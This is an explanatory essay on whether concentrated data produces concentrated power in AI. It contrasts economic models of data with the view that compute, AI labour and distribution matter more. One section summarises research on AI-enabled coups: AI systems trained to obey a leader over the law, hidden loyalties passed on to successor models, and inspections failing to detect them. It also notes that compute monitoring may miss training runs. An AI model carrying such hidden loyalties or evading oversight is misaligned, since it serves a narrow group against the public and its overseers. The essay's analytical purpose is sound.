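# Data concentration and power concentration in AI, and whether regulation can treat them separately

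## What data concentration and power concentration mean

Data concentration and power concentration often appear together in artificial intelligence (AI). Data concentration means that a few holders control most of the data of a given kind, or control access to it. Power concentration means that a few people or bodies can make important decisions without others being able to refuse them, reverse them or hold the decision-makers to account. Privacy law, competition law and newer rules for AI often rest on the assumption that spreading data out, or limiting who may hold it, will also spread power out. The assumption may be right in some settings and wrong in others, and testing it requires distinguishing between the two conditions.

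Data concentration and power concentration appear together in an example from a survey of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. One panellist, explaining a choice of top concerns, imagined that the three largest private AI companies gain significant power from holding a critical mass of data, and that they sell the data to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

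This was one person's hypothetical, not a finding of the panel, but its steps are useful to separate. Companies collect data, and holding it gives them power over somebody, perhaps customers or rivals. They then sell a copy to the government, which uses it against people who cannot stop it. Each step can happen without the next. A company may have no lawful way to use the records it collects, a privacy law may block the sale, or a court may require a warrant before the police search what the government bought. Because the companies keep their own copies, the sale raises the number of holders from three to four. The data is then slightly less concentrated by number of holders, but the people in the records face a new holder that can fine, search and arrest them.

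The panel as a whole put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" within five years at 18% (with a 95% interval from 12% to 25%), or 11% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys, and who rate only the risks they specialise in, may be more alarmed than their peers. The definition of power centralization given to panellists refers to groups with access to powerful AI systems and does not mention data. The researchers also put suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power in a single category, which they list as a limitation. The estimates therefore cannot show how much of this power the experts thought came from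 data.

### Holding data, reaching it and being allowed to use it

An organisation holds data if it has a copy on machines that it runs. It has access if it can use the data, with or without a copy. For example, a researcher who sends queries to a hospital's database has access without holding the data. An organisation has permission if law, contract or the consent of the people concerned allows its intended use. A hospital holds its patients' records but generally may not sell them to an advertiser. A company may buy a customer list but be unable to use it as planned because of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

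Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build these differences into an economic model, which they illustrate with makers of self-driving cars. Every trip produces data. The amount that one firm can put to work is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] Y

where Y is the firm's output, and so also the data its own trips generate, and N is the number of firms. The share of its own data that the firm is allowed to use is x, the share of other firms' data that it gets to use is x̃, and α is the weight of its own data relative to everyone else's. Suppose there are ten firms, α is one half and each firm may use all of its own data. If nobody shares, each firm has 0.5 units of useful data for every unit of output. If everybody shares everything, each has 5.5, although no firm has collected anything more.

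The economist Hal Varian suggested that access to data may for this reason matter more than ownership. Jones and Tonetti reply that ownership is likely to influence access, because a firm that fears displacement by a rival has a motive to hoard the data it owns. Both points seem right, so the definition of data concentration covers both control of the data and control of access to it.

Control can begin before any data exists. Unequal control, as Fisher and Streinz describe it in *Confronting Data Inequality*, includes the "power to datafy", the power to decide what becomes data. If a city never counts evictions, requiring it to share its records will not help a tenants' group that wants to study evictions.

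The size of a data store is also distinct from the number of people who decide how it is used. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes the same distinction for capital, between larger pools of money and more concentrated authority over how to steer them. A hundred hospitals could combine their records in one archive while each kept a veto over its use. If they instead kept separate archives and let one company decide who reads them, each archive would be smaller, but power over the records would be more concentrated.

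### Why data is unlike land or oil

Economists call data nonrival because any number of people can use it at once without using it up, unlike a field, which only one farmer can plough at a time, or a litre of oil, which burns once. Jones and Tonetti give as examples a million labelled images, the human genome and the US Census. Copying data costs little, but it can still be concentrated because a holder can shut others out by encrypting it, monitoring who accesses it and refusing to sell it. Jones and Tonetti point out that the idea of machine learning is public, while each car company keeps its driving data to itself.

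This makes data concentration hard to measure. Competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The index requires shares that sum to 100%. If five companies have each copied the same public web pages, each holds 100% of them, and the index has no sensible value. Concentration in this case depends on whether the five companies can stop a sixth from making its own copy.

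Data can also go stale. In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on posts from different periods of the discussion site Reddit. They tested how well each version predicted the next word in current text, then worked out how much current text would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of posts were worth as much as 50 megabytes of new ones. They also proved, for a simplified statistical setting, that even an unlimited supply of outdated data can be worth only a limited amount of current data. A rival with enough recent data can therefore overtake a firm with a huge archive, and a continuing supply of new data may matter more than the size of the archive. The seven-year figure comes from a small model trained on forum posts, so it can't be applied to other kinds of data, some of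 which, such as dates of birth, never go out of date.

Four kinds of data matter for AI, and they behave differently:

- Training text consists of the books, web pages, computer code and other writing from which a language model learns. Much of it is public, and many developers can copy the same pages.
- Records of user behaviour include searches, clicks, corrections and trips. They come into being only when people use a product, so a firm without users has to get them from a firm that has some. They are the raw material of the data feedback loop, in which users generate data, the data improves the product and the better product attracts more users.
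- Personal records, such as tax returns, medical files and bank statements, describe identifiable people. An official or a lender can act on a single accurate file, and a million other files may add nothing to the decision.
- An assistant's memory of its user is what an AI assistant stores about one person's preferences, plans and past conversations. It may be of little use to anyone else, but a user who moves to another assistant and cannot take it along has to start again.

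A rule that addresses one kind of concentration may do nothing about another. For example, requiring a firm to publish its training text would leave its users just as dependent on their assistant's memory.

### Power, and the chance to contest it

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. On this definition, power is a relation between people or organisations, and data is at most a means to it. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for tracking who gains and loses power through AI, makes the same point in more detail. It records the resources one actor has, the means by which it uses them, which of another actor's actions it can influence, and how likely it is to succeed. It also records what the first actor loses by trying and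 what the other loses by refusing. The proposal calls reducing power to resources a common mistake. Counting who holds data repeats that mistake if it leaves out what others would lose by refusing.

Discussions of AI often refer to three forms of power. One is market power, a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or exclude rivals without losing its customers. A large market share suggests market power but does not prove it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) repeats economists' warning that a firm's share may grow because it is more efficient than its competitors.

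State power is a government's ability to compel people through taxes, courts, police and armed forces. A taxpayer cannot easily go elsewhere, as a dissatisfied customer sometimes can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists authoritarian control of hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance as an example of catastrophic risk.

Control over advanced AI is the ability of a company or government to decide who may use the most capable systems, for what purposes and under what built-in instructions. The Delphi panellist who imagined the sale of data to a government also gave an example of such control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI tools owned by two companies, whose influence grows as their users' judgement weakens. This could happen without either company holding an unusual amount of data.

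Whether any of these amounts to power concentration depends largely on contestability, meaning whether the people affected can in practice challenge a decision, change provider or obtain review. Suppose two lenders hold identical files on the same applicants. One explains its refusals and hears appeals, and its customers can borrow elsewhere. The other gives no reasons and is the only lender in the region, so it has more power over applicants even though it holds the same data. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a firm's market power can turn into "private governance", where its contracts and technical choices work like public rules. He argues that the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists.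 He does not include the amount of data the provider holds among these conditions, although it may help to make the provider hard to replace.

Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when a small group severely disempowers a majority in a way that people can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

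### Data among the other inputs

To build and sell AI, a company needs data, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), algorithms, skilled staff, capital to pay for all of this in advance, and distribution (the channels through which a product reaches users, such as default settings, app stores and operating systems). Whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply has leverage over everyone who depends on it, as Akimitsu argues for the whole supply chain. Bietti (2024), in *Data is Infrastructure*, objects to treating data separately because it is inseparable from the algorithms, semiconductors and platform interfaces that surround it. This is a fair description of a large platform, but the inputs can also belong to different owners, in which case data and power may be concentrated in different organisations.

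| | Much power | Little power |
|---|---|---|
| Much data | Alphabet, the parent company of Google | The US Census Bureau |
| Little data | Nvidia, the chip designer | A start-up short of chips |

Alphabet has search and video records from a very large number of users, as well as data centres, AI models and a mobile operating system. Marciniak counts it among the firms whose control of several complementary assets gives them lasting influence over AI.

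The Census Bureau holds answers from nearly every household in the United States. Federal law lets it use them only for statistics and forbids it from releasing anyone's individual answers, so it cannot use them to tax a household, prosecute its members or refuse them a service. Its totals help determine how many seats in Congress each state receives, but the law sets the formula.

Nvidia has no comparable store of personal records or user behaviour. Yet its products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and Akimitsu gives a similar figure, about 86%, for the leading supplier. When chips are scarce, a supplier with that share can affect which AI developers grow. The Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is in a similar position one step earlier in the supply chain. Governments can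 limit this power by restricting such firms' sales through export controls.

The start-up comes from the Delphi study. A panellist recalled that it had trouble getting dedicated graphics chips from the main cloud providers, which the panellist thought favoured their established business clients. The panellist did not mention the start-up's data, so its place in the table is based on the assumption that it had little data compared with a company like Alphabet.

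All four combinations exist, so a large store of data is neither sufficient nor necessary for power. The Census Bureau's power also depends more on a legal confidentiality rule than on its records. If Congress repealed that rule and let the police search census answers, the government would gain power without collecting any new data.

Such a table cannot show causes. Alphabet's data may have produced its power, its control of distribution may have produced the data, or early success in search may have produced both. The four cases also don't show how common each combination is, because they were chosen to fill the four cells. Better evidence would come from changes that affect how concentrated data is without directly changing anything else, such as an order that opens a search engine's records to its rivals without changing its default settings, or a law that merges government files without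 giving officials any new authority.

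## The view that whoever controls the data holds the power

In his 2018 talk *Why fascism is so tempting*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes political history as a series of struggles over the most important asset of the time. In ancient times this was land, and a dictator was a ruler who owned all of it. Later it was machinery, and now it is data, so "dictatorship now means that too much data is being concentrated" in the hands of a government or a small elite. When the interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked about large companies, Harari answered that whoever controls the data is "the real government". Anderson objected that customers can abandon a company more easily than citizens can bring down a government. Harari replied that they can in theory, but a company that knew people better than they know themselves could shape their wishes, and they would believe those wishes were their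 own.

If dictatorship means concentrated data, the view is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. But Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, also gives an argument that can be examined. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century, no central office could process information fast enough to make good decisions, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. He argues that AI removes this limit, because computers can process enormous amounts of information centrally and machine learning works better with more data. Centralization could therefore change from the main handicap of authoritarian governments to their main advantage. For example, a government that put complete records on a billion people into one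 database would get much better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million.

This view explains how data could make an existing dictatorship more effective better than it explains how data creates one. Harari's example is a government that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced, and a government that can enforce such an order is already very powerful. He also describes Israeli surveillance of the West Bank, which in his account lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. There the data makes an existing army more effective. In October 2017 Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "hurt them", so they were able to act on the data even though it was wrong.

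The same essay includes a counterexample to the claim that more data wins. Google's AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, which drew on centuries of human experience. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Harari uses the match to show that machines can be creative, but it also shows a program that used no human games beating one built on a great many. A computer can generate its own practice games because chess has fixed rules, but it cannot generate a real person's medical history or work out by itself what millions of people meant by a misspelled search. The case for data as a source of power is therefore strongest for records of behaviour and records about identifiable people.

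### How a lead in users becomes a lead in data

Google's spellchecker is a simple example of the data feedback loop. Mayer-Schönberger (2025), a professor of internet governance at Oxford, recounts that about twenty years ago Google trained it on the typing errors of billions of users. No competitor could come close, because none had a comparable supply of errors. Better corrections made the search engine more useful, so more people used it and made more errors for Google to learn from.

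A loop of this kind need not end with a single firm. Aircraft makers also learn from experience, but their costs can fall only so far, so a slower rival that keeps selling some aircraft can eventually match the leader's costs. It can also hire the leader's engineers. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) identifies when a loop driven by user data does end with one firm.

Their model has two firms, which compete on quality and earn money in proportion to their share of users, for instance from advertising. If one firm's quality exceeds the other's by Δ, its share of users is D = (1 + Δ)/2, so the firms split the market equally when Δ is 0 and one firm has all of it when Δ reaches 1. The firms take turns to invest. Raising quality by an amount x costs

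c = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's share of users in the previous round, γ is the general difficulty of improving the product, and α is the importance of user data. Suppose α is 0.4 and the firms have 80% and 20% of users. The second term then adds 0.08 to the larger firm's cost for each unit of improvement and 0.32 to the smaller firm's. Prüfer and Schottmüller call a market "data-driven" when the cost of a further improvement falls as a firm's own demand rises.

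In such a market the leader can improve its product more cheaply, so it invests more. Its lead in quality grows, which attracts users and increases its cost advantage. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, from almost any starting gap, one firm will eventually take all the users if the competition lasts long enough, and that its rival will never take them all afterwards. They also calculate an upper limit on the width of the range of exceptions. If α is 0.4 and γ is 1, the starting gaps from which both firms keep some users for 30 rounds fit in a range less than 0.13 wide, out of a possible range of 2. For 60 rounds the range is less than 0.01 wide.

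Once the market has tipped, both firms have little reason to improve. The loser knows that the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops investing in improvements, and the leader can then stop too. The data the leader still collects serves mainly to keep others out. A newcomer that is no more efficient than the leader can win the market only if its first version attracts more than half of all users, and even one with better technology may decide not to try. The leader has market power as defined earlier, because it can let its product stagnate and keep its customers.

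The result depends on several conditions. Firms must compete over a long period, user data must make improvement cheaper, and the firm that collects the data must keep it to itself. If both firms could use all users' data, the cost formula would lose its last term, which is what makes the market tip. Even then, it is uncertain whether society would gain overall, because the two firms may pay for the same improvements. Quality must have no ceiling, or the follower would catch up as the leader approached it, and quality must not fade too fast. If a product loses a fixed proportion of its quality each round, perhaps because users' interests change, the better product loses more and the gap narrows. With the same values of α and γ, the proof still holds if the loss is below about 9.5% a round.

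In the model, only users from the previous round count, so an archive of old data gives a firm no advantage. This fits the finding by Valavi and colleagues that data loses value with age.

Prüfer and Schottmüller say that researchers still need to verify the mechanism in particular industries, and how much products improve with more data must be measured. The model also leaves out the other inputs to AI. Neither firm runs short of chips, and users choose the better product regardless of which search engine came with their phone. Because user data is the only lasting difference between the two firms, the model can show that data is enough to tip a market under these conditions, but not that data matters more than compute or distribution.

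### Carrying the advantage into other markets

Data from one market may also help a dominant firm in another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected when user data from one lowers the cost of improving a product in the other. When Google introduced its online maps, it already knew a lot about what people wanted from them because many of its search queries concerned places. Makers of paper maps did not have this information. If entering the second market is not too expensive, the firm can tip that one too and move on to a third. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect.

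In *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch extends this reasoning to generative AI. She directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. She argues that the largest firms get their advantage from combining four kinds of data, rather than from any single dataset: data their own users and operations generate, data they license from others, data they collect from the open web, and synthetic data, which AI models produce. A firm benefits from the data it already has, but it benefits more if it can set the terms on which others get data and if its products bring in new data every day.

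Google, again the main example, trains models on material from its search engine and YouTube, then builds the models into search, where people's queries and clicks provide material for the next round of training. It has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks the site's terms of service. Radsch doubts that synthetic data will help smaller firms catch up, because good synthetic data requires a good model, and good models have so far required large amounts of real data.

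Her own evidence on licensed data gives the view less support. Reddit made deals with both Google and OpenAI, and she finds exclusive agreements between content owners and AI developers "extraordinarily rare". She concludes that licensed data is unlikely to decide who wins if several buyers can continue to license it, although a licence that comes with cloud credits or a place in a company's products can tie the seller to that company. She also notes a continuing dispute about how long data advantages last when people use several services at once or when more data brings diminishing gains.

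On web data, she argues that publishers cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI features without risking their place in its search results, so most have little real choice. But Google can impose this choice because publishers need the readers its search engine sends them. In this case, Google already had power through its control over distribution, and it used that power to obtain the data.

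### How knowledge of people becomes power over them

The feedback loop depends on data about very large numbers of users, but data can also give its holder power over an individual. In *Rule by Data* (2020), Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, describes how companies turn data about people into a business. They record what people do on their platforms and devices, then combine and analyse the records until they can predict how people will behave. They sell the use of these predictions to clients, such as shops or political campaigns, but keep the data, so they can sell the same knowledge again. The clients use the predictions to influence what people buy or how they vote, and the responses supply more data.

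Pistor argues that control of data changes the nature of a purchase. In an ordinary market, neither side knows exactly what the other will accept. But suppose an airline could tell from a traveller's messages that she had to reach a funeral by Friday. It could raise her fare, and she would have no comparable knowledge of the airline's costs or what other passengers had paid. Pistor argues that data is valuable because it gives its holder this one-sided certainty, and she concludes that the source of the technology companies' wealth is "not exchange, but domination".

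Her argument is stronger still because watching one person also produces information about that person's family, friends and colleagues, so someone who refuses to be tracked may still appear in other people's records. Companies also don't need the state to grant them ownership of data, because they can control access to it by technical means. A firm can lock its database and exclude others largely without the courts that landowners and patent holders depend on.

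"Power" here can mean prediction, pressure or manipulation. Prediction means knowing what someone is likely to do, and data contributes to it directly. Pressure also requires control over something the person needs. *Preventing Data Authoritarianism*, a shorter statement of Pistor's position published by Project Syndicate, warns of a world in which digital records determine who gets credit, transport or health care. A landlord with the same records but no flat to let could not use them to pressure anyone. Manipulation means changing what people want, and it requires a way to reach them and messages that work. Harari fears this power most when he imagines a dictator who cannot provide good health care but can make people love him. It is also the least certain of the three, since an accurate prediction of a person's vote does not by itself show how to change it.

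### Why the holders of the view disagree about the remedy

Harari wants to stop too much data from gathering in too few hands, and asks engineers to make distributed processing at least as efficient as centralized processing. He considers letting governments take over the data, which would curb large companies, but warns that people may be no better off under overly powerful governments. He admits that data ownership is harder to regulate than land ownership, because data moves instantly and anyone can copy it. Pistor would stop most data collection. *Preventing Data Authoritarianism* proposes a ban on data harvesting, with exceptions for safety and for services designed in their users' interest. Such a ban could still work after companies have built up huge stores of data, because rule by data needs a constant supply of new data.

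Mayer-Schönberger shares this worry but proposes almost the opposite remedy, a legal duty to give others access to data. He thinks the usual alternatives fail. Breaking up a company such as Meta would treat only a symptom, because another large platform would probably take its place. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model supports this point, since two successor companies that each kept their own users' data would start close to level, but one would still be likely to take the whole market. Mayer-Schönberger thinks privacy rights fail because using them takes time and brings each person little benefit, so most people leave the effort to others and the platforms carry on as before. Legal ownership of data would require complicated licences, which a large platform can negotiate more easily than a start-up.

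An access duty removes the need to negotiate, and it rewards firms for finding uses for data instead of hoarding it. Mayer-Schönberger's precedents are the free signals of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which created a multibillion-dollar industry, and a 1950s settlement that made the American telephone company AT&T license its transistor patents to US firms for free. Both spread innovation, but they are weaker evidence about power over data. The US military still operates GPS, so users gained access to the signals but no control over them. Other firms can copy a patented invention once and keep it, whereas a rival search engine would need fresh data continually. Mayer-Schönberger also reports that companies never use at least 80% of the data they collect, often because they lack the skills or the habit of looking for value in it. That is a good argument for letting others try, but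 it also means that most holders of data gain little power from it.

When firms hoard data for fear of being displaced, everyone else can suffer. Jones and Tonetti imagine hospitals that each train software to recognise skin cancer on images of their own patients. All the hospitals would diagnose better if every developer could use every image, but each may gain too little from selling its images widely to do so.

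In Jones and Tonetti's main numerical example, firms that own the data sell 13% of it to others, while the best share for society, allowing for people's wish for privacy, is 56%. Welfare is then about 93% of what it could be. If consumers own the data, they sell 49% and welfare rises above 99%. If selling data is banned completely, welfare falls to 40%. Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration of how the forces interact, not as measurements of a real economy. All the firms in the model are alike, so none is dominant. The example therefore shows that exclusive control of data can be wasteful even when no firm has an unusual share of it, and this waste is a different harm from concentrated power.

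Mayer-Schönberger rejects consumer ownership, and his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is largely about the cost of making deals. In their model, intermediaries buy and resell data at almost no cost of their own, while he expects the negotiations to be slow and expensive. Jones and Tonetti's result also requires that consumers cannot sell their data exclusively to one firm. If they could, each firm would pay its customers to keep the data from its rivals, and firms would hoard data again.

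All these proposals for wider use assume that one firm's data is useful to another. *Is data nonrivalrous*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's reply to the model, points out that Tesla might organise its driving data so unusually that records from Uber or Waymo would be useless to it. Sharing would then bring no gain, and a rival would lose nothing by being denied Tesla's records, though it might still be harmed by having too few drivers of its own.

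The two mechanisms also call for opposite remedies. Giving user data to more firms weakens the feedback loop. But if the danger is that someone knows too much about a person, each additional organisation that holds the data can also predict that person's behaviour or apply pressure. Prüfer and Schottmüller try to avoid this by having firms share anonymised data, and Mayer-Schönberger by concentrating on nonpersonal data. *Preventing Data Authoritarianism* disputes that such data can be kept separate from personal data. A phone's location signals may carry no name, but anyone who follows them from a home to a workplace can soon work out whose phone it is. How much data can be shared without exposing people depends on whether such records stay anonymous once others have them.

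### What must be true for the view to hold

Controlling user data gives a firm power over its rivals only if more data keeps improving products at the scale the leaders have already reached. Rivals must also be unable to buy, copy or generate a good substitute, and data must be the main thing they lack. A start-up with a perfect copy of Google's search records would gain little if it could not afford the computers to process them or persuade phone makers to offer its product.

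Records give their holder power over people only if they let it do something it could not do before. A government that pools files to check citizenship, for example, gains power if officials can then find or refuse people they would otherwise have missed, and gains more if those people cannot get a mistake corrected.

For the view to be correct, the data must also be the source of the power. If a company collects data because it already controls how people reach the internet, or a government because it can already compel people to answer, taking the data away may leave the source of the power in place. The view is therefore testable. If it is correct, a dominant firm should begin to lose users to its rivals if they obtain the same data and nothing else changes.

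## The view that AI power comes from computing, AI labour and distribution

Other writers on AI think spreading data would do little to prevent dangerous concentrations of power, because they expect the most dangerous power to come from chips, AI systems that can replace human workers, and control over how products reach people. *Extreme power concentration*, by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is one of the fuller statements of this view. It concerns a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, and it barely mentions who holds data.

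### What automation would change

Hadshar points out that powerful people need other people's work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can strike, leave or refuse, so their leaders have to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with a large workforce of AI systems would not have to convince anyone. The group would gain most if it alone had the best systems, and companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

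Automation could also move income from workers to the owners of capital. By Hadshar's figures, about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI systems did most of this work, much of the money could go to whoever owned the systems and the chips they run on.

A single developer might also pull far ahead by automating AI research. AI systems would improve the next AI systems, so this feedback loop would not need users, unlike the data feedback loop, in which users improve the product. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its systems become good enough to make its research four times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would previously have taken two years. Even if the rival then speeds up just as much, the gap in capability will be four times as wide as before.

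Hadshar treats all of this as uncertain. The loop may be weak or fade quickly, which would let others catch up, and competition may keep good models spread among many actors. In a survey she cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116.

### Three routes to political power

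An advantage in AI labour is not enough by itself to put anyone in charge of a country, but Hadshar describes three ways it could lead to that, and thinks they would reinforce one another.

Power grabs are attempts to take over existing institutions. Someone who controlled enough military AI systems could stage a coup without soldiers. They might have commanded the systems from the start, secretly corrupted them or hacked them. Coups have sometimes needed very few people. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win if others hesitate to intervene, and Hadshar suggests that powerful AI could help plotters confuse or outmanoeuvre their opponents. She also considers a more speculative scenario where a group has so much more skilled AI labour than anyone else that it can overpower a state through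 strategy and persuasion.

Economic forces could make existing institutions matter less without anyone seizing them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. In a more extreme case, one country or company could outgrow everyone else. A country with 55% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would have over 99% of world output after twenty years. To do so, it would have to keep its technology from spreading throughout and give up some gains from trade. Hadshar calls these economic routes "quite speculative".

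Epistemic interference means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together against it. It could be deliberate, through secrecy or lobbying by AI, or accidental, if events moved too fast for people to follow or AI advisers favoured the companies that built them. Distribution matters a great deal because a biased adviser has little effect if nobody consults it. In a scenario invented by Hadshar, a company supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. The company has this influence because officials rely on its systems, regardless of who owns the records those systems analyse.

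Data about people appears mainly in the third route, where AI could tailor its efforts to influence each member of Congress. None of the policies Hadshar lists would break up or limit stores of data. Her list shows which policies she would consider first, but it is weak evidence that data is unimportant, because she doesn't compare data with the other inputs.

### Whether limits on data would prevent a coup

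*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the seizure of power in more detail and identifies three risk factors, one of which is AI that is loyal to a leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. If a government replaced them with AI systems trained to obey the head of state instead of the law, nobody would be left to refuse. A limit on data would probably not prevent this, because a developer can write this loyalty into a system's instructions and reward it during training, and neither step requires a large store of records.

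Hidden loyalties are harder to assess. An executive, an official or a foreign agent could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to work normally. If developers then used that system to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to AI used by armies and ministries. A cap on how much data the company may hold would not stop this. But Hadshar points out that a hidden loyalty might require very particular training, which inspectors could spot in the training data. A rule that let them see the data could therefore help, even if it did not spread the data among more companies. Strict confidentiality could get in the way. Inspection may also fail because auditors don't get enough access, or because outsiders whose own AI is much weaker miss the loyalty.

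The remaining risk factor is exclusive access: a few people could be the only ones able to use AI that far exceeds everyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. This can happen even if all the training text is public, because the company or government that controls the finished model can keep others out. Requiring the leader to share its training text would help a rival that lacked only text. A severe limit on everyone's training data might stop anyone from building such a strong system, but it would do so by slowing AI as a whole.

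### Why compute looked easier to regulate

Compute seemed easier to regulate than data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can detect compute, measure it and restrict access to it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can block the sale of a chip, but they can rarely recall a file once people have copied it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments can apply controls at a few points in the supply chain.

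Concentration is also easier to measure for chips than for data. Two companies cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once, so shares of the world's chips add up to 100%.

Regulators can also count the operations that go into a model. For the first stage of training a language model, engineers often use the approximation

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values the model adjusts as it learns) in use for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just below 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models. Because D is part of the formula, a limit on compute is also an indirect limit on how much text a model of a given size can learn from.

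Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls on computing could harm privacy and themselves centralize power. An agency that decided who could buy chips would hold the kind of power that proponents of this view fear.

Counting also depends on information that developers often keep secret. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable AI models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But about half of the 1,102 notable models had no figure, and many of those were the newest leading models. A regulator with legal powers could demand the figures from developers, while outside researchers have to estimate them.

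### How much progress comes from algorithms

A more serious difficulty is that developers are learning to do more with the same compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. A threshold based on the size of one training run can therefore fail to cover a very capable model.

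The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, a tenth of the old one. McCandlish expected the change to bring more Claude models under the rules, and said regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

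*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a smaller cluster is enough to train a dangerous model, monitors may miss it. A reply noted that "most" does not rule out that the strongest Claude models used more than 10²⁶, so the old threshold may still cover them.

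Part of the gain comes after the first stage of training, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* repeats an example from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The model produces much of its own experience, as AlphaZero did through practice games, so a developer needs problems with checkable answers and enough compute for the model to attempt them many times.

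What people call algorithmic progress may also include better use of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They trained small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed for a given result at this scale about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025.

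All the collections were public, so this result supports the view that data is the source of power less strongly than it seems to. The gain came from gathering more of the web and filtering it better, which requires skill and compute but no exclusive data. The experiments were also small, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They add that better model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

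If algorithms matter more and chips less, the advantage of regulating compute shrinks. Training methods, like data, are nonrival, hard to count and easy to copy once they leak. But a stolen method may be of little use without chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help only in large training runs. In his invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A start-up limited to small training runs would gain much less from the design than a large company would.

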